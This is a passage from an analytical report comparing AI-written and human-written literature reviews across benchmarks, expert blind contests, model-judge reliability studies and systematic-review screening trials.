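*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to academic reviewing and uses human-written reference texts. Each AI system receives the abstract of a recent computer-science paper and has to write the paper's related-work section, which explains how the research fits into earlier work. The main test uses 63 papers from April to June 2025 that conferences had accepted. The systems can search only the preprint server arXiv, and the software hides anything published after the paper, which makes copying difficult.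 However, the sections are short, at under 1,000 words and 23 references on average.

The software scores seven things and compares several of them with the original section. OpenAI's deep-research agent, which ran on o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, had the highest overall score.

| Measure | Human author | GPT-4.1 with search | o3 with search | OpenAI deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
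| Organisation (win rate against the human section, including ties) | 50% | 56% | 85% | 86% |
| Key facts included | 100% | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Relevance of sources | 59% | 49% | 61% | 63% |
| Important references included | 100% | 5% | 17% | 19% |
| Prominence of sources | 100% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Citations that support a claim | about 90% | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| Sentences with full support | about 85% | 47% | 50% | 14% |

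The human author scores 100% on three measures because the original section is the answer key. For the last two rows, Patel and colleagues checked a small sample of human citations by hand because the software scores them too low.

The judge found the agent's sections better organised than the human ones, but they contained fewer than half of the key facts and a fifth of the important references. OpenScholar scored only 4% overall on this benchmark, far worse than its earlier success against doctoral students and postdocs would suggest. It used a weaker model, and the software counted only arXiv links as references, which may have penalised a system with its own collection of papers.

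Patel and colleagues stress that no system averaged more than 31% overall. This average is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. Here the very low score is for prominence, which compares the median citation count of the system's sources with that of the human's sources. Patel and colleagues' own program, DeepScholar-ref, scored 29% overall with GPT-4.1 and o3. Without prominence, its average rises to 53%, overtaking OpenAI's agent, which rises only to 36%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on treating citations of famous papers as a mark of a good review, which examiners could reasonably dispute.

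The table also allows an unusually direct comparison between a reasoning model, o3, and a non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1. Both come from the same company, the tested versions date from within two days of each other in April 2025, and both used the same search program. o3 found three times as many of the important references. However, DeepScholar-ref found just as many with GPT-4.1 as o3 had, by filtering and ranking its search results more carefully. A better procedure could make up for the lack of a reasoning model, at least on this task.

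Patel and colleagues also gave their program the important references, to see how it would do with a perfect search. With GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, the share of key facts it included rose from 31% to 53%. Search was therefore a large part of the problem, but even with the right papers the program left out almost half of what the human author had chosen to include.

### Whole surveys and questions about them

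*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's deep-research agent and three programs built to write surveys on 20 computer-science topics, each paired with a published human survey. A judge graded each complete AI survey against the human one, which had a fixed score of 5.

| System | Outline (1–5) | Content (1–5) | Questions on details (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey with GPT-4o | 3.88 | 4.03 | 1.58 |
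| SurveyForge with GPT-4o | 4.01 | 4.03 | 1.48 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 with a Gemini Flash model | 4.37 | 4.20 | 3.19 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.57 | 4.42 | 1.97 |

For the last column, software generated questions from technical passages in the human survey, and a language model tried to answer them using only the AI survey. An answer scored zero if the AI survey lacked the evidence for it. One question was how the tiles and pixels in an image-rendering method correspond to the way a graphics chip organises its work. The AI surveys almost never made such connections.

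OpenAI's agent did much better on general questions that any survey of a topic might answer, such as how the field developed or where it is heading. It won more than half of the comparisons in six of seven categories. Sun and colleagues found that most AI surveys included a section on future research, which human authors sometimes leave out, but seldom drew the main ideas together. Most summaries in the AI surveys reworded the cited sources without assessing which ones mattered.

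Most of the doctoral dissertations that Boote and Beile marked also offered little synthesis. Sun and colleagues compared the AI systems with well-cited surveys by specialists, a far higher standard than a typical student's review, so a system could do badly on their benchmark and still pass at master's level.

The results also depended on the age of the topic. OpenAI's agent averaged 4.60 for content on the ten topics with older human surveys and 4.24 on the ten with newer ones. Sun and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the larger and better-organised literature on established topics. They told the agent not to use existing surveys, but this instruction only partly prevents copying.

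### Which models the benchmarks have tested

DeepResearch Bench gives the clearest comparison of successive models on the same task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 28.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 40.7. Those scores equal about 40% and 69% of the reference report's marks. The newer model's reports were fuller, with more than three times as many supported citations, and citation accuracy stayed at 94%.

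OpenAI's models improved less steadily. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 33.5 with search, slightly below the 35.1 scored by a search version of the older GPT-4o. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a new release number is a poor guide to how well a model writes reports.

Papers kept using early agents for comparison long after those agents were released. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (January 2026) still lists OpenAI's agent among the leading competitors, with a score of 46.45, almost the same as in the original study.

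DeepScholar-Bench also doesn't show how much newer models have improved. Patel and colleagues designed it so that they could release new questions every month, which prevents models from memorising the answers. A later set has 200 questions in fields that include physics and economics, but the systems they ran on it used Llama 4, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released in April 2025.

*SurveyLens* (2026), a multidisciplinary benchmark, includes results for a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, just before the strict deadline. The systems interpreted a request for a survey very differently. Gemini 3 Pro without research tools wrote about 9% as many words as the human authors and cited 6% as many references. Gemini's deep-research agent wrote about a third as much as the humans, with a third of the references. AutoSurvey wrote four times as much as the humans, with almost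 the same number of references. These figures reflect default behaviour more than ability, since a user could ask Gemini for a longer text.

The published results of these benchmarks include no model released in 2026. They mainly cover systems from the first half of 2025 and include little about the second half, which also falls before the strict deadline. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the strict forecast and hardly any evidence against the lenient one.

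*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) presents a newer system of the same name, which writes surveys partly for AI readers. Its developers tested it by giving a coding agent a single survey as its only source on the literature. The agent did better with DeepSurvey's text than with surveys written by humans or other programs. This is the developers' own result, and a coding agent needs different things from a survey than an examiner does. Still, the test measures whether a survey helps its reader, so it doesn't need a judge to decide which text seems better.

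### How a model judge grades

A model judge is a language model that receives the text, a rubric describing each score, and sometimes another text for comparison. It returns a score or a preference. In Go and colleagues' tests of LiRA, the full reviews were too long for the judge to process at once, so it graded coverage and relevance one section at a time and structure from the headings alone. It therefore could not check whether the text of one section contradicted another.

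Judges are also lenient when they have nothing to compare a text with. When Sun and colleagues repeated their grading one chapter at a time, without the human survey as a reference, the published human surveys had the lowest average score for content, 4.67 out of 5. SurveyForge averaged 4.98, AutoSurvey 4.96 and OpenAI's agent 4.81.

The scoring procedure can determine whether AI appears to have surpassed human authors. When the judge read whole surveys, it gave AutoSurvey 5.00 for depth without the human survey as a reference and 3.72 with it. But the second procedure isn't a fair test of parity either, because it gives the human survey full marks in advance.

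LiRA's reviews averaged 22,000 tokens and AutoSurvey's 50,000. AutoSurvey's reviews mentioned more of the names and technical terms found in the human reviews, and in computer science they scored slightly higher for coverage. Go and colleagues attribute this largely to length, since a longer text is more likely to mention any given item. Examiners set a word limit and would probably mark down a review twice as long as necessary.

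In the grading by chapter, human surveys averaged 4.38 for fluency and AutoSurvey's averaged 4.97. Model judges may prefer text that resembles their own, the bias that Musgrave raised about AI referee reports. Or AI systems may write more smoothly than busy researchers, many of whom are writing in a second language. We can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

Judges may prefer models from their own family, and DeepResearch Bench is particularly open to this bias because Gemini filled all three roles. Du and colleagues have some evidence against a large effect, since their judge's average scores for four agents correlated at 0.995 with experts' averages, and judges from OpenAI and Anthropic also exceeded 0.96. However, with only four agents, the correlation can easily be high if one or two are clearly worse than the others.

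A judge may favour whichever text comes first. When Du and colleagues swapped the order of the agent's report and the reference, their judge's agreement with experts fell from 71.3% to 69.6%. Patel and colleagues reduce this problem by showing their judge each pair in both orders.

### How often judges and experts agree

Du and colleagues ran the largest comparison of a model judge with human graders. More than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise graded reports from four agents on 50 Chinese tasks, with three experts per task. The judge's choice of the better of two reports matched the experts' choice 71.3% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68.4%).

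Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge is reliable. It also shows that people find it hard to agree on the quality of a research report, since two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. The experts agreed so poorly on 13 of the 50 tasks that the team left those tasks out of some of the analysis. On the other 37, the per-task correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' averaged 0.60.

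Agreement fell to 66.6% without the comparison with a reference report, and to 58.9% when the judge had only a simple instruction to score the report. This is a good reason to distrust any result obtained by simply asking a chatbot to score a review.

Wang and colleagues asked experts to rank 20 AI-written surveys and compared their ranking with that of AutoSurvey's judges. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement. With only 20 surveys, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

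Patel and colleagues checked their model judge against 11 doctoral students. It agreed with the majority of the students on 71% of the comparisons of organisation and 83% of the decisions about which facts were vital. The published percentages for organisation are all multiples of one seventh, so the 71% may come from as few as seven pairs of texts. Different model judges usually ranked the systems similarly, but judges trained on much the same writing could share a bias.

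This level of agreement is useful for ranking AI systems, because random errors partly cancel out over 100 tasks. Averaging does not remove a consistent preference for long or machine-like prose, which matters most when AI text is compared with human text. The forecast requires that comparison, but Du and colleagues' experts compared only AI reports.

Even an accurate grade of the final report gives an incomplete picture of how an agent searches and reasons, which is partly why *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adds checklists to the tasks in DeepResearch Bench. This matters less for a postgraduate review, since examiners also mark mainly the finished text, but seeing how the agent searched would help developers find out why a review had missed an important paper.

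### One bibliography as the answer key

Coverage looks more objective than a judge's opinion, but the result depends on whose bibliography supplies the answer key. Suppose a related-work section has 23 references, of which 8 are essential and the author chose the other 15 from 60 equally suitable papers. A second author, just as good, cites the same 8 and picks 15 of the 60 at random. On average, 15 × 15/60 = 3.75 of those will match the first author's choices, so the second author's coverage is

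(8 + 3.75) / 23 ≈ 51%.

A good section would therefore appear to miss half the literature. A system could score higher by imitating the first author's tastes without writing a better review.

Patel and colleagues try to avoid this by counting only the references that a language model labels as important. In the example, the second author would then score 100%. But in a check against doctoral students' opinions, the labels matched on 66% of references, and the students thought an author could omit or replace about 28% of those labeled important.

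Labelling errors alone can't explain why OpenAI's agent found only 19% of the important references. Even if the agent had missed every wrongly labelled paper, correcting the labels would raise its coverage to only about 26%, which an examiner would still have good reason to criticise.

The measures of key facts and details have the same problem. DeepScholar-Bench takes its key facts from the original section, and SurveyBench takes its detailed questions from passages in the human survey. If two specialists surveyed the same topic, each survey would probably do badly on questions drawn from the other. A score of 2 out of 10 for an AI system is hard to interpret without knowing whether a second specialist would score 3 or 8.

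The human-written surveys used as answer keys may also not be very good reviews. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks chose them mainly for high citation counts or a coherent structure, without checking their academic value. It proposes grading whether a survey organises and synthesises the research, compares and criticises the main studies, and identifies gaps worth pursuing. These criteria are much closer to what examiners look for than word overlap or the number of matching references.

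Even with better criteria, a benchmark would need a human score for comparison. Grading a second human review of each topic with the same software would provide one.

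## Reviews judged by experts

Experts preferred human-written literature reviews to AI-written ones in about three out of four decided cases when they didn't know which was which. This result comes from *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports about 3,000 expert judgements. The comparison tests the forecast more directly than any automatic benchmark, because people who knew the field read the reviews and could look up the sources.

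### A blind contest between drafts

Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 judges with experience of writing AI papers. Each judge filled in a questionnaire about their research areas, publications and the papers they knew best, and the team gave them only topics from those areas. The topics came from a pool of more than 3,000 survey papers on AI, each published between 2022 and 2025 and cited more than 50 times.

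Judges saw two drafts side by side, in random order and without authors' names, and had to explain their choices in writing. They answered five questions about each pair: which draft covered the literature better, which supported its claims better, which organised the field better, which suggested more important and less obvious research, and which they would rather start a literature review from. For each question they could pick a draft, call a tie or reject both. They were told not to reward smooth writing or a long reference list for its own sake.

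The main result comes from the last question, which the team calls overall utility. AI systems won 208 of the 904 decided matches against human drafts, or 23.0%. If the matches were independent, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so AI systems as a group were far below the 50% that would mean parity.

Zhao and colleagues call the human drafts "expert-written" but don't say who wrote them. If the drafts are the well-cited surveys that supplied the topics, the AI systems faced a much higher standard than most journals set, let alone examiners. Some judges would probably also have recognised a survey they had read, and so known which draft was human.

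The team also converted the results into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a player rated D points below an opponent should win this share of their games:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The team says AI systems trail humans by roughly 200 points on structure and research suggestions, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 24% for the weaker side. The table shows the formula's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the AI system with the highest overall rating.

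| Question | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Gap | Implied win rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 1,787 | 1,633 | 155 | 29% |
| Support for claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 29 | 46% |
| Structure | 1,503 | 1,322 | 180 | 26% |
| Research suggestions | 1,522 | 1,273 | 249 | 19% |
| Overall utility | 1,669 | 1,449 | 220 | 22% |

GPT-5.2 did almost as well as the human drafts on support for claims, which is where people most often expect AI writing to be weak. Some of that closeness may be noise, because experts who judged the same pair agreed on this question only 56% of the time, and disagreement pushes win rates towards 50%. But they agreed no more often about research suggestions, where GPT-5.2 did worst. They agreed on overall utility 86% of the time.

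The 23% figure covers nine AI systems whose ratings varied widely. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research came next after GPT-5.2, with an overall rating of 1,286, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1,136. OpenAI's deep-research agent had 874, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested as a plain language model, had 400.

These ratings don't fit the number of wins. On the usual scale, they imply that GPT-5.2 would beat a human draft 22% of the time, Sonar 10% and Claude Opus 4.5 4%. If all nine systems had faced human drafts equally often, the ratings imply they would have won about 5% of those matches overall. They actually won 23%, more than the ratings imply for even the best system. The ratings therefore seem to exaggerate how far behind the AI systems were, and the win count is safer to rely on.

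The best system also presumably did better than the group. For example, if GPT-5.2 played a third of the matches and the other systems won 15% of theirs, GPT-5.2 would have won 39% of its own. This is only an illustration, because Zhao and colleagues don't publish its separate record against human drafts, but its win rate may have been much closer to even than the pooled figure.

Two programs designed for research reports and surveys came closer to the human drafts. The team tested them on some of the topics and calculated new ratings. Open Deep Research, from the software company LangChain, was 80 points behind the human drafts on overall utility, which implies a win rate of 39%. It was only 12 points behind on structure. SurveyForge was 107 points behind on overall utility, which implies a win rate of 35%.

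The AI systems did worse in a pilot study on biology topics, where three agents, including GPT-5.2, averaged 674 points below the human drafts overall. The gaps were again largest for structure and research suggestions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that biology reviews are harder to organise because they combine evidence about molecules, cells, circuits and whole organisms.

A literature review can have a good reference list and still make a field seem more settled than it is. One judge, comparing two AI drafts on the brain's dopamine reward system, marked down the one by Claude Opus 4.5 because it didn't explain that researchers have no single agreed account of how the system works.

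Other comparisons also favour human surveys. In *SurveyGen*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) had evaluators compare AI surveys with published ones in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. The AI surveys stayed on topic about as well as the human ones but fell short on coverage and critical analysis. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports a clear advantage for human surveys over those its own system produced. For instance, the AI survey on using language models to find information omitted work on ranking search results and did not discuss future research.

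### Calibrating a model judge with expert votes

Zhao and colleagues also had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, judge 500 of the matches. It ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts had, but ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten instead of first.

The team then built LitJudge, which shows the judging model relevant examples before each verdict. These include up to three earlier matches between drafts with a similar structure and three on similar topics, all with the experts' votes, plus three research suggestions from human drafts. With Qwen as the judge, the correlation between its ranking and the experts' ranking on overall utility rose from 0.47 to 0.79. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 0.81 to 0.98. The choice of examples mattered, because the same number of randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's correlation to only 0.63.

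A correlation across about ten entries can change a lot when one entry moves, and the human entry is the most likely to move here. The model research suggestions also came only from human drafts, so LitJudge may partly have learned to prefer suggestions that resemble them. Zhao and colleagues recommend using LitJudge to develop and screen systems but not to replace experts, and they warn that it could favour fashionable topics and familiar styles.

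### Repeating a review that humans have already done

Another kind of test asks AI tools to repeat a published literature review. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a 2025 review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz, who was the lead author of that review, and his co-authors had found 102 articles containing the exact phrase. Four were specifically about the plume, 14 used it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it in passing.

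The study has four steps, which match the four tasks in the school-hours example.

Five tools searched for the articles using the same prompt. Two of them, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The team ran these two again after logging in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

| Tool | Model | Articles found, out of 102 | After library login |
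|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Logging in raised coverage from 41% to 80% for Codex and from 15% to 77% for Claude Code, with the same models. These gains are larger than most of the gaps between models in the benchmarks. Subscriptions were only part of the reason, because logging in also got the agents past websites that had blocked them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its site had blocked Claude Code, so the agent found none of the 11 in the set. Codex, which the site didn't block, found 8. Some older articles in the journal *Weather* are online only as scanned images, which a phrase search can't search.

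A good review would not need most of these articles, since 84 of them only mention the plume. In the first round, each of the five tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discuss it substantially, leaving gaps that an examiner would have noticed.

*Interpreting each paper.* Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, each received all 102 articles and built a database with one row per article. All three correctly marked the 18 substantial articles as substantial. However, Codex also marked 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. These errors are more informative than the 18 correct answers, which a program could match by marking every article as substantial. A review based on these databases would greatly overstate how much researchers have written about the plume.

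The tools were much better at copying text than at judging it. Codex gave 100 quotations, all word for word and with the correct page number. Claude Code gave 101 accurate quotations but got three page numbers wrong. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for more than half of the rest.

*Synthesising across papers.* The three tools then wrote on each of ten themes, including how the term had changed and where researchers disagreed. Two of the study's authors scored each piece from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A was Schultz, and reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review.

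| | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,624 | 3,919 | 7,480 |
| Articles cited | 41 | 27 | 79 |
| Writing quality (A / B) | 4.2 / 2.9 | 3.6 / 3.1 | 4.4 / 2.8 |
| Depth and breadth (A / B) | 3.3 / 2.6 | 3.0 / 2.9 | 4.3 / 2.9 |
| Accuracy (A / B) | 4.2 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 3.8 | 4.3 / 3.6 |
| Insight (A / B) | 3.4 / 2.3 | 3.2 / 2.4 | 4.2 / 2.5 |
| Usefulness (A / B) | 3.3 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 2.3 |
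| Average (A / B) | 3.7 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 2.9 | 4.3 / 2.8 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were mostly accurate but that both reviewers found little insight in them. Reviewer B's scores fit this conclusion, but reviewer A's are harder to reconcile with it. Reviewer A, who had led the human review, gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight and 4.4 for usefulness. The two reviewers gave exactly the same score only 24% of the time.

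Some of the errors were serious. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. Both of its direct quotations were wrong. It attributed one to an article that doesn't contain it; the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. None of the three tools identified Spain as lying on the air's path from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the air comes from.

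A citation audit would have missed another error. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, and several of the articles support that description. But according to the paper that first described the plume, it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. One of the main points of the human review was that later authors misuse the term in this way.

The tools probably did worse because the prompt penalized unsupported claims, required a page number for every statement and included no request for interpretation. The prompt also helped them, because four of the ten themes came from problems identified in the human review, so the tools didn't have to find those problems themselves.

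NotebookLM listed four research gaps, all of which the articles had already stated. Codex and Claude Code also worked out gaps themselves, and several were close to the human review's recommendations, such as tracing the origin of the air across many events and studying plumes that produce no storms. Reviewer A mainly complained that all three tools strayed into subjects broader than the plume. Identifying gaps was one of the AI systems' better results, although the human review was already public and the models may have learned its conclusions in training.

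All these tools ran on models released in 2026, so a success would have counted only towards the lenient deadline. Their failures are also weak evidence against the strict forecast, since the models available in 2025 would probably not have done better at the same task.

### When researchers edit the draft

Lahlou and colleagues varied how much of the work people did. Claude first wrote two reviews of food systems from different lists of papers. The researchers then edited the second review and had Claude develop it further.

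| Version | Who did what |
|---|---|
| A | Claude chose the papers and wrote the review |
| B | Researchers chose the papers and Claude wrote the review |
| C | Researchers edited B |
| E | Claude improved B and C, then combined them |
| F | Claude toned down E at a researcher's request |

The researchers thought A and B looked competent at first but weaker on closer reading. Both described what papers were about but did not always include their findings. B correctly reported that nature conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, then cast doubt on whether market-based change was viable. The paper it cited had used the figures to show that subsidies were essential, so checking only the numbers would have missed the change of emphasis.

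One researcher spent eight hours identifying the eleven papers missing from B and working them in. The team estimates that drafting a review from existing notes would usually take less time. A word limit may explain some of the omissions, since B had 1,500 words for 31 papers, or about 48 words each. C grew to about 3,300 words. The researchers used some of the extra space to explain the field's main theory, which B had criticised without describing, and to add a competing theory that Claude had not mentioned.

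Further work with Claude made the text more extreme. Saadi Lahlou asked Claude to apply its own criticisms of B and C, and it produced 8,847 words suggesting that real change might require land occupations and food riots. It also kept the "transformation paradox", a concept Lahlou had invented while editing, as if it belonged to the literature. When he asked for a milder version, Claude wrote one. A student who didn't already know the field could not have told which version represented it best.

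The comparison has serious weaknesses. The researchers judged their own edits and knew which version was which, and nobody outside the team scored the texts. C was more than twice as long as B, so it had room for more detail. The comparison included no review written entirely by people. The team also used Claude's analysis as part of its evidence that C was better, although Claude's input showed that the person asking had written C. The study gives convincing examples of what can go wrong but can't show how often an examiner would fail an AI review.

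### Studies with better results for AI

*LLMs for Academic Workflows* (Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby, 2026) reports a much better result. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 20 reviews about AI in education, and two specialists scored them on 15 criteria, including synthesis, analysis and accuracy. The average score was 56 out of 75. Eighteen reviews were rated "good", two "excellent", and none only a pass or a fail. If those bands matched an examiner's, AI would have met the master's standard with a model that was more than a year old at the strict deadline.

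The reviews rated good probably don't match postgraduate work. Any score above 45 counted as good, and a review that got 3 out of 5 on everything would score 45. One review, on ethics and bias in educational AI, scored 57 even though it contained a sentence about training AI to play the computer game StarCraft and cited neither of the two researchers whose work the specialists considered critical. Chaudhry and colleagues call many of the reviews descriptive and repetitive, and say that experts must refine such reviews before using them. They included no student reviews for comparison, and Chaudhry is affiliated with ResearchPal, which sells AI research tools.

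In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, experts compared summaries of about 300 words by researchers and by GPT-5's deep-research mode. The AI summaries averaged 8.06 for quality and the human ones 7.97, effectively a tie. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so this result counts towards the strict forecast. But the experts hardly agreed about which summaries were good (the reliability of their ratings was 0.06, where 1 is perfect), so a real difference in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

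The human writers in *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* were closer to postgraduate level. Four surgeons in training and ten AI text generators wrote short reviews on a topic in liver surgery, and three experienced surgeons had little success in telling which were which. They were right 79% of the time, but answering "AI" every time would have scored 71%, because ten of the fourteen texts came from AI. The reference lists were easier to tell apart, since PubMed, a medical database, contained all of the trainees' references and only 46% of the AI generators'.

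The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from studies with negative conclusions. GPT-5.2 nearly matched experts on support for claims, Open Deep Research nearly matched them on structure, and the lead author of the Spanish-plume review gave Claude Code's synthesis an average of 4.3 out of 5. In all three cases the judges didn't know who had written the text, and none of the results came from a company selling the system.

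### Why the results differ

The spread of ratings in *LitReview Arena* shows that the choice of model makes a large difference when everything else stays the same. But the choice of model doesn't explain why results differ between studies. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest model with a known release date, got some of the best marks, while reviewer B gave much newer models less than 3 out of 5.

| Study | Newest AI model tested | Human text for comparison | Available by the end of 2025? |
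|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Expert-written drafts | Yes, all nine main systems |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | The AI draft after human editing | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Well-cited published surveys | Yes |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | None | Yes |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | None scored | No |

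Access to papers explains a lot about coverage but less about synthesis. The Spanish-plume tools had the full text of every article when they wrote their syntheses, but reviewer B still found the syntheses uninsightful. When Bao and colleagues supplied the human author's references and outline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage of the human survey's key points rose only from 50% to 55%. Their systems saw only abstracts, however, so full text might have helped more. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, specialists tested four deep-research tools in early 2025 and had to supply a list of essential papers because the tools included landmark ones inconsistently.

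Scores depend at least as much on the judge as on the model. In the Spanish-plume study, the two reviewers gave the same Claude Code text average scores of 4.3 and 2.8, a wider gap than either reviewer saw between the three tools. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by using many judges and asking for a preference instead of a mark.

The human baseline probably explains most of the rest. In 2024 experts preferred answers from the best version of OpenScholar to those by doctoral students and postdocs 70% of the time (75% excluding ties), but these were short answers that took people about an hour. Newer systems then won only 23% of matches in *LitReview Arena*, where they had to write longer texts and compete with experts' reviews.

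None of these studies compares AI reviews with the literature reviews in students' theses. AI systems with a 23% win rate against experts could still write reviews as well as doctoral students do, because students might lose to the experts' drafts just as often. If they did, the rating formula would predict an even contest between the students and the AI systems. Including some thesis reviews in the same blind matches would test this directly.

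## Trials on systematic reviews

Testers can score a systematic review one step at a time, whereas examiners have to judge a narrative review as a whole. Reviewers write a protocol, search databases, screen what they find, extract data from the studies they keep, appraise each study's risk of bias and usually pool the results statistically. For a typical review, two or three researchers screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*.

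The boldest claim to have automated systematic reviews concerns otto-SR, a program from a team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, June 2025) reported that otto-SR had reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in total, in two days. The team estimated that this would have taken people about 12 work-years. Otto-SR uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extracting data, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page written for health librarians. Both models came out in the first half of 2025, so otto-SR's successes count towards the strict deadline.

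### Protocol and search

There is little measured evidence about protocols, because a protocol has no correct answer to compare it with. In the school-hours example, reviewers would have to decide before reading the papers whether teachers' grades and exam scores both count as attainment, and whether to analyse them separately. An AI system that combined the two would hide the most interesting pattern in the five papers.

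More than 30 authors from evidence-synthesis organisations wrote the RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). In the extracts Cochrane has published from the 2026 edition, RAISE allows a language model to suggest questions and draft a protocol if a person checks the output. It warns that suggested questions may be irrelevant or overlap with past reviews.

To search for studies, reviewers write a query such as ("start times" OR "bell times") AND (grades OR exams), run it in several databases and publish it so that others can repeat the search. A search agent changes its queries as it reads, which makes its searches harder to repeat. RAISE accepts agents such as Elicit for exploring a subject early on, but not for the formal search.

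Clark, Barton and colleagues concluded in a 2025 systematic review, quoted in a King's College London library guide, that the evidence does not support using generative AI without human oversight. They thought it might help people with most tasks other than searching. Part of the difficulty is access to paywalled papers, which made a large difference in the Spanish-plume study.

Later steps can't recover studies that the search missed. If the search finds 80% of the relevant studies and screening keeps 95% of those, the review includes 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the relevant studies.

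### Screening

Testers describe screening with two rates:

sensitivity = relevant records kept / all relevant records

specificity = irrelevant records rejected / all irrelevant records

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, 50 of them relevant, and a system's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The system keeps 47.5 of the relevant records on average, so it misses two or three. It also keeps 5% of the 4,950 irrelevant ones, about 248. Its precision, the share of kept records that are relevant, is therefore only 16% (47.5 of 295). The system would still be useful, since people would have 295 records to check instead of 5,000.

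Precision depends heavily on how rare relevant records are. With 2,500 relevant records out of 5,000, the same system would have a precision of 95%. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models, the newest from 2024, on a balanced set of 800 records, where the highest precision was 92.7%. The best combinations of model and prompt then screened 119,695 records from repeated searches for 23 Cochrane reviews, and their precision ranged from 0.4% to 9.6%. At 0.4%, a person would have to read 250 records to find one relevant study. Sensitivity on the full set ranged from 75.6% to 100%, so some combinations missed nearly a quarter of the relevant records.

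Results also vary between models and reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested models on five reviews, each with 485 to 3,966 records to screen and 20 to 70 eligible studies. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, depending on the review, and cut the reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut it further in most cases but found only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Two of the reviews were still under way, so the models could not have learned their final lists of studies in training.

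Otto-SR's team tested it on 32,357 records from five published reviews and compared it with graduate-level researchers following the traditional procedure, in which two people screen each record. Otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, against 81.7% and 98.1% for the researchers. Applied to the 5,000 records in the example, those rates would give these averages:

| | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant records kept | Precision |
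|---|---|---|---|
| Example system (95% on both) | 2.5 | 248 | 16% |
| otto-SR | 1.7 | 104 | 32% |
| Two researchers | 9.2 | 94 | 30% |

Otto-SR and the researchers would leave about the same amount of reading, but the researchers would miss more than five times as many relevant studies as Otto-SR.

The pairs of human reviewers in the otto-SR test missed 18% of relevant studies, a surprisingly poor result. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which a single reviewer missed 13%. The two studies used different reviews, so the pairs may have had harder material, and the best human sensitivity in the test on 800 records was 77.5%, lower than the pairs' 82%. Even so, a team of experienced reviewers might have narrowed otto-SR's lead.

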